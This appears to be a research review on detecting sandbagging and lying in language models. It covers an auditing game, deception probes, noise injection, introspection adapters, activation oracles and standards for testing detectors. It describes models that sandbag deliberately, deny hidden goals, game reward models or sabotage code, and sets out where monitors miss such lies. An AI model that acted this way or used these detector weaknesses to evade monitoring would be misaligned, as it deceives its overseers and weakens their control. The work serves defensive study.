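The blue team judged one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. At first, the team was so sure of Cedar that it called Cedar the only model fit to deploy. If we treat the team's estimates as detector scores, their AUROC is 0.33 for the first phase and 0.58 for the second. These figures are very rough because there were only five models. Taylor and colleagues also think the blue team probably exaggerated its confidence to meet the conditions for winning.

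Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question. If a model's score then rises sharply, it may already have had the ability. Cedar improved sharply across several tests, and training on one kind of question also raised its scores on others. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges, but Taylor and colleagues did so afterwards. Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points, whereas giving it the password had raised the score by only 13. The size of the increase therefore doesn't measure how much ability the model was hiding.

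### Deception probes on Cedar and Oak

The blue team built its probes by telling each model to play an honest or a dishonest character, adding a true or false statement, and training a linear classifier to tell the two roles apart. It then applied each probe to that model's test answers.

The probe worked on Cedar, giving it higher deception scores than the honest reference model on many of the tests, at both a middle layer and the last layer. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that Cedar's scores were also higher without the password than with it. The difference remained when they accounted for whether Cedar's answers were right, so the probe was not simply detecting mistakes. Noughts and crosses was an odd exception, with higher deception scores when Cedar played well than when it blundered.

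The probe failed on Oak. Its scores were no higher when Oak was sandbagging than when Oak had the password, possibly because a model can fail a hacking challenge by using its tools badly, without saying anything false. The red team had included such tasks partly because it expected deception probes to do poorly on them.

That is probably not the whole explanation, because the probe also failed a simpler check. The blue team instructed each model to underperform and looked at whether its deception scores rose as its results got worse, but Oak's scores did not. The problem therefore seems to lie partly in the probe itself. Taylor and colleagues suspect that some of Oak's unrelated speech habits, such as overusing double negatives, disrupted the probe's training. The check at least stopped the blue team from trusting a bad probe. After the game, the team trained probes on examples of sandbagging,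 but these did no better on Oak.

The blue team gave little weight to the probes on Cedar either, although the probes were right. The team couldn't be sure what the probes had learned to recognise, and their scores were hard to compare between models.

### Why the benign models looked guilty

Baobab had the same double negatives as Oak, and they caused spurious jumps in its deception scores. The blue team noticed this but had no clean way to correct for it. An automated reader of Baobab's answers also wrongly flagged a score of 49.9% on hard science questions as suspicious because it was so close to half.

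The most striking case is Yew, a copy of the honest reference model with extra layers that did nothing. It appeared larger than the reference model but had the same abilities. The blue team expected a model of that size to perform better, and gave Yew a 95% chance of sandbagging. Nothing in Yew's processing could have justified this estimate, because the model that the team already trusted worked the same way.

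The Maple results show that detecting deception can depend heavily on the trusted data. The blue team used a small set of harmless conversations to decide what probe score was normal, and Maple's test answers scored high by comparison. With a larger and more varied set, the answers no longer appeared deceptive.

An honest model may also have abilities that ordinary prompting does not bring out. Some prompts that should not have helped, including Bible verses, raised the scores of benign models. Fine-tuning on one correct answer raised Baobab's score on the science questions by 10 percentage points, and the reference model made a similar gain on another test. An auditor who treats any improvement as proof of sandbagging would accuse honest models.

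In an easier trial game, where the benign models had no odd behaviours, the blue team made no false accusations. The real game is closer to actual use, because the models that developers release have odd behaviours too.

Taylor and colleagues tried ten methods, including those they explored after the game. None was an outlier detector fitted to trusted activations, so the game doesn't test that approach directly. It does show that a trusted set would be hard to find, because the blue team had no questions on which it could be sure that a suspect model was not sandbagging.

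Developers may find it easier to remove sandbagging than to detect it. A single correct example restored both sandbaggers' performance on the task it came from, and a developer who only wants to measure ability accurately need not care if honest models improve too. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than a model that sandbags for its own reasons.

### Adding noise to the weights

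One of the ten methods needs no examples of sandbagging. The defender adds random noise to a model's weights and runs the test again. Noise should make an honest model's answers worse, but it may improve a sandbagging model's answers by disrupting whatever makes it underperform. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) describes this improvement as a reliable signal of sandbagging across various models and datasets.

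Taylor and colleagues found that adding noise was a much less reliable way to detect sandbagging in Cedar and Oak. They divided the best accuracy under noise by the accuracy without it. This ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant, but far too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagger. For models prompted to sandbag, the ratio was typically about 2.

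The difference may arise because a model prompted to underperform has that instruction in its input, whereas a fine-tuned model does not. *White Box Control at UK AISI*, an earlier research update from the institute, concentrated on models instructed to sandbag and on the narrower question of whether an evaluator with few resources can detect sandbagging known to be deliberate. A detector's success on prompted sandbagging would be weak evidence that it would catch a model that learned to sandbag through training.

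### Introspection adapters

Cedar and Oak later served as tests of a method for getting a model to describe its own hidden behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several hundred copies of one model, giving each a known behaviour such as playing down fire risks. They then trained one small set of added weights, the introspection adapter, so that any of these copies would describe its behaviour when asked. To audit a new version of the same model, the defender attaches the adapter and asks the model general questions about unusual habits.

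With the adapter attached, the two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, claimed some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of their responses. Models that had other hidden behaviours but did not sandbag made such claims in 15.8%. An auditor can ask hundreds of questions, so a gap of this size would be easy to measure. Variation among models that do not sandbag is a harder problem. If some of them reach 30%, the rate for Cedar and Oak is only weak evidence of sandbagging.

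Shenoy and colleagues had no benign version of Llama-3.3-70B for comparison, and they say they cannot definitively conclude that the adapter detects sandbagging. The copies used in training included password-locked sandbaggers, and the adapter's reports mostly followed that pattern. A typical report was that the model would get questions about current events wrong without a password, which was not true of Cedar or Oak. The adapter may have detected something about sandbagging, or only a similarity in how the models had been trained.

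The evidence is stronger for other hidden behaviours. AuditBench is a set of 56 models, each with a concealed behaviour such as deferring to users or serving a country's interests. An automated investigator identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that examined the models' internals. Another model had learned to exploit dozens of biases in the system that scored its answers. It described 16 of 52 such habits with the adapter and two without it, but never stated that its aim was to get a high score.

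The adapter may also have some use where activation-matched finetuning has none. Shenoy and colleagues tested it on two behaviours that the base model already had before the adapter's training began, so they were normal for every copy. The adapter still reported them in 8–10% of responses, down from 22–26% when the behaviour was new. That rate is low, and the adapter often reports nonexistent behaviours when applied to a base model. Unlike an anomaly detector, it was also trained on hundreds of labelled examples, which gave it some information about what to detect.

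### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations without seeing the text they came from. An auditor could ask it whether a model is deliberately underperforming. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* reports that these oracles beat earlier methods on three of four auditing tasks, even though they had not been trained on activations from the fine-tuned models under audit.

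There is little evidence on detecting sandbagging. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Agarwal and Agarwal that found only a weak signal in a model fine-tuned to sandbag. The study had no matching honest model for comparison, so the signal could have come from either the sandbagging or the fine-tuning.

Oracles have other problems that would make a positive answer hard to trust. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that oracles' answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and that oracles fabricated details when asked for specifics. In some apparent successes, the oracle had inferred the nearby text from the activations and paraphrased it. An oracle that reports sandbagging may therefore only be repeating that the prompt mentioned a test.

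An auditor also needs to know how much confidence to place in each answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that the numerical confidence an oracle reports for its own answers carries no useful information. The researchers got better estimates in other ways, such as repeating the question and measuring how often the answers agreed. *Telling FIBS* instead makes the oracle choose between fixed answers, which gives a score that researchers can compare with a probe's.

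## Whether detectors of one kind of lie find another, including sycophancy

A detector trained on one kind of lie finds some other kinds well but misses others almost completely. It tends to miss sycophantic lies. Most of the evidence comes from probes, which learn from labelled examples of lying. Anomaly detectors learn only from trusted inputs, so the evidence applies to them only indirectly.

### What probe results can tell us about anomaly detectors

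An anomaly detector can detect a new kind of lie even when a probe trained on another kind fails. Suppose a model has three uncorrelated internal measurements, each with a variance of 1. False statements of fact raise the first by 3, sycophantic lies raise the second by 3, and lies about a hidden goal raise the third by 3. A probe trained on false statements of fact would rely on the first measurement, so its AUROC would be 0.98 on those statements and 0.5 on the other two kinds of lie. An anomaly detector that used Mahalanobis distance from the honest answers would have an AUROC above 0.9 on all three, without any examples of lying.

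Real models have far more measurements, though. With 1,000, ordinary variation in the other 999 would mask the change, and Mahalanobis distance would score only 0.56. The probe would still score 0.98 on false facts, because its labels show which measurement matters.

Testing a probe on the kind of lie it was trained on shows whether the activations contain a usable difference between lies and honest answers, while testing it on other kinds shows whether different lies produce similar activations. If they don't, a detector's success on one kind of lie is weak evidence that it will detect the others, even if it is an anomaly detector.

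Real lies may be closer to the case with 1,000 measurements. When Ying and colleagues plotted Llama 3.3 70B's activations along the directions in which they varied most, honest and deceptive answers were mixed together. The answers differed along directions with less variation, so a spectral method would probably miss the difference. In Anthropic's sleeper agents, by contrast, the direction of greatest variation on coding prompts appeared to correspond to the trigger.

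### Nobody appears to have tested an outlier detector on sycophancy

No one appears to have published a test of an outlier detector on sycophancy. Haselhorst and colleagues did not include it among their four hidden behaviours, and the quirky models of Johnston and colleagues respond to a name rather than to a user's opinion.

Mahadik and Skapars (2026) come closest to such a test in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* They had a small Llama model play sycophantic characters, such as a flatterer and a yes-man, and blunt ones, such as a critic and a sceptic. They took the difference between the average activations for the two groups as a direction and used it to score answers from five sycophancy datasets. This had some success without any labelled answers from those datasets. But the researchers had to choose characters that represent sycophancy, so the method used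 information that an outlier detector lacks.

The sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, and ordinary probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them. A detector that works on one sycophancy dataset may therefore fail on another.

Labelled examples make sycophancy easier to detect. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) looks for sentences in a model's written reasoning where the model commits to agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion. Classifiers identified these sentences from activations with 74–85% accuracy in four models of up to 8 billion parameters. Sycophantic reasoning was also more distinctive than correct reasoning, which is mildly encouraging for anomaly detection. The monitor in *MONICA* (2025) is also a supervised classifier. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives its internal signatures of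 sycophancy by comparing sycophantic answers with normal ones.

### Probes for false statements miss sycophantic lies

Ying and colleagues wrote true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. "A triangle has three sides" is true by definition, and "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true within a story. On Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one kind scored above 0.95 on that kind and also worked well on the other four.

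The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. Each lie had an honest counterpart with the same question and the same biography of an expert user, but in the counterpart the user preferred the model's original answer, and the model kept it. A probe therefore could not score well just by detecting that an expert had expressed an opinion.

Several probes from earlier research also failed on these lies. One was contrast-consistent search, which is trained without labels. It searches the model's activations for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite truth scores. Training without labels is therefore not enough to make a detector general.

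However, a probe trained on sycophantic lies detected other sycophantic lies almost perfectly. The model contains the information needed to detect these lies, but the other probes used the wrong direction.

### What a score below 0.5 means

A detector with an AUROC below 0.5 usually ranks honest answers as more suspicious than lies. At 0.28, it does so for 72% of pairs of one honest answer and one lie. Such a detector responds to a real pattern, but the pattern is reversed in the new data.

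In the study by Ying and colleagues, the probe that scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth was trained on an unusual kind of lie. They told the model, "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." A true statement then breaks the user's expectations, so they labelled it as the lie. A probe that learns to flag true statements in this setting will tend to flag them elsewhere too, so the low score is partly a result of the labels. A true statement made under this instruction is not deception in the sense used here, so the result shows more about how probes go wrong than about how deception works.

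Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, discuss a more worrying reversal. Models in one part of the Liars' Bench test collection deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question even though they have shown they know it. The benchmark's own probe for Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.12 on these lies. A version of Mahadik and Skapars's deception direction, rebuilt for the larger model, scored 0.148 at the same layer.

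Wording explains part of the problem. Of the 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, so a rule that flags every such denial scores 0.916 without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," some of which were lies and some honest. At the middle layer, the directions built from role-play did no better on Llama than random directions can do.

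A direction built from the model's knowledge worked better. It was the difference in average activations between questions that the model could answer and questions that nobody could, with the same denial written after each. It distinguished lies from honest denials in the same words on two of the four models, did so only by a small margin on a third, and failed on the fourth. The backdoor tests with a fixed three-word reply had no control of this kind.

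### A shared direction may not mean a shared mechanism

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their kinds of truth and lying, and it did well on every kind, including sycophancy. So the kinds share a direction, even though training a probe on only one of them doesn't recover it.

This is weaker evidence of a common mechanism than it may seem. In the example with three measurements, a probe that adds the first two would score 0.93 on both false facts and sycophantic lies, although these have nothing in common, and 0.5 on lies about a hidden goal. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general directions in real models may also be combinations of specific ones. In an experiment on a smaller Llama model, pushing activations along most of the specific directions made correct answers slightly more likely relative to wrong ones, while pushing them along the general direction had the opposite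 effect. They warn that new types of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector.

They also found a way to predict which probes would transfer. If two probes use the directions $w_A$ and $w_B$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations in the test data, the similarity is

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

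The correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, whereas the angle between their directions explained only 56%. Two probes can point in very different directions and still give similar scores, because their directions may differ mostly along dimensions where the activations hardly vary. But a defender can't use this correlation to predict performance on an unknown kind of lie, since calculating it requires a probe already trained on that kind of lie.

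Post-training, which turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, seems to make a model represent sycophancy less like other lies. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in two Llama models before post-training. Afterwards, they scored 0.62 on the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 on the 8-billion-parameter one. These figures come from different probe settings than the 0.55 above. In two pairs of Qwen models, the change appeared with only one of the settings tried, so its size depends on the method. Still, a detector that works on a model may need retesting after further training.

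### Lies from prompts and lies from training

Researchers can get a model to lie by instructing it to or by training it to lie without instructions. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared the two methods in *Did you lie?*, using 13 model organisms whose beliefs they had checked. They checked because they had examined seven existing families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

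Their model organisms cover seven hidden behaviours, nearly all trained into two versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. For example, one organism invents citations when asked about AI safety, and another does badly at maths in English but not in other languages. Each organism mentions its behaviour in its private reasoning but denies it in its reply.

The researchers used tasks that depend indirectly on the belief to check that it went beyond a trained denial. One organism assumes that its user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate into French a sentence about going to the bakery, it used the feminine form "allée". Across such tests, the gender organisms acted on the intended belief 60% of the time in the older Qwen version and 78% in the newer one. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming.

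Cooney and colleagues then trained separate detectors for each model. The table compares instructed lies with the organisms' trained lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, instructed | AUROC, trained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
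| Probe trained on statements paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, but its AUROC fell only to 0.75, meaning it still ranked a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer about 75% of the time. Part of the problem was therefore probably the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary conversations.

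The detectors failed for different reasons. On gender lies produced by instruction instead of training, the first and third detectors still did badly, so they seem not to work on that kind of lie at all. The second reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that its drop on the trained lies was due to how the model learned to lie. A detector may therefore need separate tests for what the lie is about and how the model came to tell it.

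A fourth detector, a language model that read the private reasoning, reached 0.82 on the trained lies. It had an advantage partly because the researchers had kept the organisms' answers only when the reasoning revealed the belief.

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors across 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. All four did better on instructed lies as model capability rose, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This contrasts with Johnston and colleagues' suspicion that detection may get harder as models improve, but Cooney and colleagues did not measure the trend for trained lies.

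### Broader training data and more powerful probes

*Telling FIBS* (October 2026) reports much better results on the same hidden behaviours. The researchers collected 163,016 conversations, in most of which earlier text shows whether the last statement is false, and trained four types of probe on them. They then tested whether the probes could tell eight organisms' false denials of a hidden goal from honest denials of goals the organisms did not have. Seven of the organisms came from Cooney and colleagues.

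The strongest evidence of transfer is that probes trained on falsehoods visible in the text could detect falsehoods that no reader could identify. The four probes had median AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.91, and an activation oracle had a median of 0.94. Simply asking each model organism whether it had responded truthfully, and measuring how strongly it leaned towards "No", gave a median of 0.91, as good as the best probe.

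In a separate comparison on the seven shared organisms, their most powerful probe, a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of the final exchange, had a median AUROC of 0.94. The best probe of Cooney and colleagues had 0.75. The extra power explains between about half and all of the gap, depending on the layer chosen for comparison. Any remainder could come from the training data or differences in the questions.

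The main weakness is that the probes miss many lies. With a threshold that wrongly flags at most 2% of honest answers, the most powerful probe caught a median of 40% of the lies across the eight organisms, with a range of 5% to 94%. Al Zami and colleagues found a similar limit on Liars' Bench, where none of six detectors caught half of the lies on any model at a 1% false-positive rate.

The maths sandbagger was the hardest case, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.64 for the four probes. Its reasoning tends to describe being "trained" to underperform instead of simply underperforming, and the researchers suggest that it may not fully believe it has the goal when it has no maths problem to solve. When they tested this by adding an earlier turn in which it got a maths question wrong, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. But that turn also added visible evidence against the model's denial, and the probes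 had learned from conversations with such evidence, so the improvement may not mean that the probe detected a hidden belief.

The eighth organism provides a better control. If the system prompt describes the user as a business customer, the model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs. If the prompt describes the user as a free customer, the model has no such goal. It denies the goal in both cases, but the denial is false only for business customers. The probe separated the lies to business customers from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.997. It flagged only 2% of the denials to free customers, so it wasn't just responding to the words.

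*Telling FIBS* also includes a test that resembles sycophancy, in which a hint pressures a model to change an answer it had given ten times out of ten. On Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the most powerful probe detected these switches almost perfectly. The probe read the model's response to the follow-up question "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?", which may explain why it succeeded where Ying and colleagues found failure. The model's own preference between "Yes" and "No" worked about as well as the probe. Asking about a suspected influence may therefore be more effective than looking for signs of lying in the original answer, but a defender has to suspect the influence first.

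### Instructed and spontaneous lies

If a model lied in real use, it would usually do so without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lying with and without instructions in Llama 3.1 70B. In the instructed case, the prompt told the model to invent something or leave something out. In the spontaneous case, the prompt described a situation with an incentive to deceive, and another model judged whether the reply was honest.

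Probes trained on spontaneous lies transferred almost perfectly to instructed ones, with an AUROC of 0.999. Probes trained on instructed lies reached at most 0.918 on spontaneous ones. The average changes in activations for the two kinds of lie were also partly aligned, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions.

The gap was much wider when the probe had to identify the type of deception. A probe trained on spontaneous lies identified all instructed inventions and 92% of instructed omissions. A probe trained on instructed lies identified only 16% of spontaneous inventions and 39% of spontaneous omissions. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so probes trained on them learn something more general. These results come from one model and artificial scenarios.

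Detection also depended on when the probe was applied. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, even a probe trained on spontaneous lies scored only 0.604 on other spontaneous lies. It scored 0.981 when applied to the reply. Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes needed only the end of the prompt, as does the activation-matching method of Haselhorst and colleagues. A detector that detects a planted trigger at the end of the prompt may miss a lie that develops during the reply.

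*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports weaker detection of spontaneous lies. Its lie detectors scored 0.90 to 1.00 on instructed deception but only 0.53 to 0.72 on deception without an added instruction. Fewer than one in ten of the deceptive test replies were spontaneous, so an overall score would have hidden most of this failure.

Matching the probe to the type of deception seems to help. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the best single probe raised AUROC by only 0.032 over the baseline, while matched probes raised it by 0.108. The larger figure is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the matches after seeing the results. Matching also requires knowing which type of deception to expect.

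### What this implies for detectors tested on image triggers

A probe tested on a new kind of lie keeps the direction it learned from the old one, but a defender who moves an anomaly detector from images to language refits it to the language model's trusted inputs. Poor transfer of probes between kinds of lie therefore doesn't prove that an anomaly detector would fail on language models.

The probes' failure to detect sycophantic lies makes success on image triggers weaker evidence that an anomaly detector will catch deception in language models. Those probes had been trained on the same model and the same layer, with hundreds of labelled falsehoods. Image tests use a different kind of network and involve no lies, so they can't show which kinds of lie differ enough from honest processing for an anomaly detector to flag. Even a successful test on one kind of lie wouldn't show that the detector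 catches others.

Results on image backdoors are probably most relevant to lies that produce a strong internal signal early and consistently, since many image triggers do the same. Some instructed lies may produce such a signal, but the evidence on spontaneous and sycophantic lies is much less favourable.

Researchers could test directly whether an outlier detector catches sycophancy, using the pairs that Ying and colleagues have already built. They could fit the detector to cases where an expert user prefers the model's original answer, then see whether it flags cases where the model switches to please the user. A trained probe can tell these cases apart almost perfectly, so the activations contain the needed information, and a failure would show a limit of the outlier detector.

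## What tests would justify a claim of generality

Flagging the sycophantic answers in those pairs would support a claim about only one kind of lie in one model. A claim to detect deception in general needs much more. To begin with, the test's trusted data, thresholds and frequency of anomalies must match real use, which is the fourth premise. The image results don't meet this requirement, because Keenan and colleagues tuned their thresholds using the right answers and tested nearly as many triggered images as clean ones. Those choices are reasonable for comparing detectors, but they make the results a poor guide to how a detector would perform in a deployed chatbot.

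### Five claims and the evidence for each

"The detector works" can mean at least five things, and each needs a different test.

| Claim | Test that would support it | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It works on this attack | New clean and triggered inputs, for an attack and a model that the developers already used | Other attacks |
| It works on new attacks | Whole families of attack that played no part in choosing the detector or its settings | Other models |
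| It works on new models | Models from other training runs and developers, which the detector's builders have never examined | Other kinds of data |
| It works on language | Language models with varied replies, where the builders refit the detector to trusted prompts and change nothing else | Behaviour that nobody planted |
| It works on untrained deception | Lies that nobody trained or told the model to tell, with evidence that the model represents them as false | Kinds of lie missing from the test |

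A detector that works on several language models may still miss a new type of trigger in each of them, so evidence of generality across models doesn't establish generality across triggers. It also matters how much the builders change the detector between tests. The TrojAI teams rebuilt trigger inversion for each domain, so the technique's results support a claim about the technique rather than about any one detector.

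Cooney and colleagues sketch how such tests could be used in a safety argument. Suppose a developer wants to claim that there is less than a 5% probability that a model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of the developer's control. Nobody can check this directly, but the developer can measure how often a detector misses lies in a test, then argue that the miss rate would be no higher for the model in question. Most of the doubt is about whether the test result applies to that model, since measuring the miss rate is routine.

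### Held-out families and held-out models

To test a claim about new attacks, developers need to set aside every example of a family of attacks for testing, such as all triggers that depend on a prompt's subject. A random split of the data can't test this claim. If prompts with the same trigger appear in both the development and test data, the test only measures whether the detector can find that trigger again.

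This applies to anomaly detectors too. Although they never train on anomalies, their developers still choose the layer, the score and how to combine layers. Suppose a developer tries 20 useless detectors on 50 normal and 50 anomalous prompts. By chance, each AUROC will vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. If the 20 results are independent, the best will typically be about 0.61, which looks like a weak but real signal but would fall back to about 0.5 on new data.

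Whole models also need to be held out, as when TrojAI kept its test models on NIST's machines and EleutherAI saved Llama for a final check. Even a carefully guarded benchmark becomes less informative once many researchers have tuned their methods to it. Jenner and colleagues consider this a significant risk, since methods may score well by exploiting a benchmark's flaws.

### Settings and thresholds fixed beforehand

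The developers should also fix the threshold before they score the test data, using only inputs that a defender would have. A small error in setting the threshold can change a study's main result. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a deception probe with a reported detection rate of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate. Their written method averages the probe's scores over each reply, then sets the threshold so that 1% of ordinary replies exceed it. Their released code instead pooled the scores of individual tokens from all the replies and set the threshold at the 99th percentile. When Cooney and colleagues tried to reproduce the probe using the written method, the detection rate on role-played lies fell from 96% to 73.2%.

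AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it would not have revealed the problem. A report on a detector should therefore give the detection rate at the chosen threshold and the false-positive rate measured in the test.

### Harmless novelty and matched controls

The normal inputs in a test should include harmless ones that differ from the trusted set, such as questions about a new programming language or a tax rule that changed last week. Without them, a detector that only flags unfamiliar subjects could appear to detect deception. Suppose 1% of harmless requests to a chatbot concern subjects missing from the trusted set, and the detector flags half of these. That alone produces 5,000 false alarms per million harmless requests. Researchers should report the false-positive rate on unfamiliar inputs separately, because an overall rate of 0.5% would not reveal that those inputs caused the false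 alarms.

Other controls should share a cue or an output with the anomalous cases, but the model should reach its answer in the ordinary way. For the sleeper agent that sabotages code, general questions in prompts that give the year as 2024 would share the cue.

To control for the output text, a test needs honest answers that read like the lies. Cooney and colleagues also asked their gender organisms about the user's age and hair colour, where a denial of knowledge is true. *Telling FIBS* describes a closer match, in which two models deny having the same hidden goal but only one has it. With the private reasoning removed and a threshold set on other data, a probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. But the two models were trained differently, which may have caused other differences in their activations. The model that had a hidden goal only when serving business customers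 avoids this problem, because the same weights produced both the lies and the honest denials.

### Evidence that the model is lying

A test can't show that a detector missed a behavior if the model never learned that behavior. Llama, for example, never learned the faulty rule in three of the EleutherAI tasks. A test of deception has to show both that the model behaves as intended and that it represents its statement as false.

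*Telling FIBS* accepts three kinds of evidence of what the model believes. The conversation may already contain the fact, for instance in the output of a tool the model used. The model may give the true answer when the researchers remove the pressure to lie and change as little else as possible. Or the model may have been trained in a way that let it succeed only by learning the fact.

Removing the pressure isn't straightforward, because a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini kept to this identity so firmly that they think it really believed it was Qwen, and so wasn't lying when it said so. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent who assures the president that a breached facility is secure. It wrote its answer like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and gaze. Models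 given such prompts almost always stopped role-playing when told to. An honesty benchmark would count the agent's assurance as dishonest, but the model may only have been writing fiction.

Labels taken from a model's written reasoning have a different weakness. If researchers count an answer as deceptive only when the reasoning reveals a plan to deceive, they will label a deceptive answer as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its plan. A detector could then score well just by recognising talk of deception.

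Errors in the test data can also lead researchers to reject a good detector. One test of lying uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, and counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers the same question correctly under harmless framings. Checks by Cooney and colleagues suggested that about a third of the questions in the underlying collection had faulty or ambiguous answers. If a third of the answers counted as lies were actually honest, a perfect detector would flag only two thirds of them, and its AUROC would be about 0.83.

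Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a way of detecting the lie. Cooney and colleagues describe this limit as circular, and better checking can't remove it. The model organisms whose beliefs they checked, for example, reveal those beliefs in their private reasoning. Any test with trustworthy labels therefore contains only lies that some method can already expose, and these may also be easier for other methods to detect.

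### Results for each family, and simple baselines

A detector that scores 0.99 on nine families of lie and 0.50 on a tenth averages 0.94, but it is useless against a model whose lies all belong to the tenth. Researchers should report the score for every family, including the worst, and the number of examples in each. The lowest score among several small samples will be low partly by chance, so researchers should retest that family on new examples before drawing a conclusion.

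The tests should also compare the detector with the simplest methods that might do the same job, such as searching for the reply when a backdoor always produces the same one, or having another language model read what a lying agent did. *Telling FIBS* makes this comparison for agents that secretly carry out a second task. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 in one set of environments and 0.980 in another, while the best monitors that read only the agents' actions reached 0.977 and 0.976. The probes scored slightly higher, but their clearest advantage is that they cost far less to run.

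Questioning the model directly is another simple baseline, but it needs its own controls. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions about goals and training to an ordinary copy of Llama 3.3 70B. It falsely confessed on four, including one about whether it had a hidden objective.

### Few alarms are genuine when lies are rare

In most tests, about half the cases are anomalous. In real use, deception may be very rare, which changes what an alarm means. If a fraction $\pi$ of answers are deceptive, and a detector flags a fraction $d$ of those and a fraction $f$ of honest answers, the share of alarms that are genuine is

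$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

In *Telling FIBS*, the most powerful probe caught a median of 40% of lies at a threshold meant to flag at most 2% of honest answers. If one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, a million answers would include 100 deceptive ones, and the probe would flag 40 of them at that median rate. If it also flagged 2% of the 999,900 honest answers, it would raise 19,998 false alarms. Only 40 of the 20,038 alarms, or about one in 500, would be genuine.

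Catching more lies would barely help, because even if the probe caught every lie, only about one alarm in 200 would be genuine. For half the alarms to be genuine while catching 40% of lies, the probe could flag only about one honest answer in 25,000.

Showing that a detector meets such a standard takes a lot of data. If it raises no false alarms on $n$ honest answers, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. To support a rate of one in 25,000, a developer would therefore need roughly 75,000 honest answers without a false alarm. A high AUROC does not show that a detector meets the standard. If honest and deceptive scores followed normal distributions with equal variance, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 would catch only about a quarter of the lies at that false-positive rate.

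Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. A first scan looked for signs of internet access in about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe, or one incident per 2.3 million flagged transcripts. Reviewing this many alarms is feasible if a second model can do it, but not if each one needs a person.

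### How many families are enough

Passing a test on many families of lie doesn't prove that a detector will catch the next one. Suppose researchers decide in advance what counts as a failure, such as catching fewer than half the lies in a family. They then test ten held-out families and the detector passes on all of them. If the true share of families on which it fails is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{10}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

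$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26.$$

If a detector is tested on ten families and fails on none, it could still fail on up to about 26% of families, at 95% confidence. With one failure in ten, that limit would be about 39%. Lowering it to 5% would take 59 families without a failure, and 1% would take 299.

More examples from the same families don't help justify a claim of generality. A thousand prompts about one hidden goal give a precise score for that goal, but they still count as one family. Copies of a behaviour in similar models also add little. For instance, Cooney and colleagues' 13 organisms count as seven families at most.

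The calculation also assumes that the families are a random sample of those the detector will meet. In practice, researchers choose lies they have thought of and know how to produce, so the sample excludes any kind of lie that nobody has imagined. The real uncertainty is therefore larger than 26%, and no formula gives its size.

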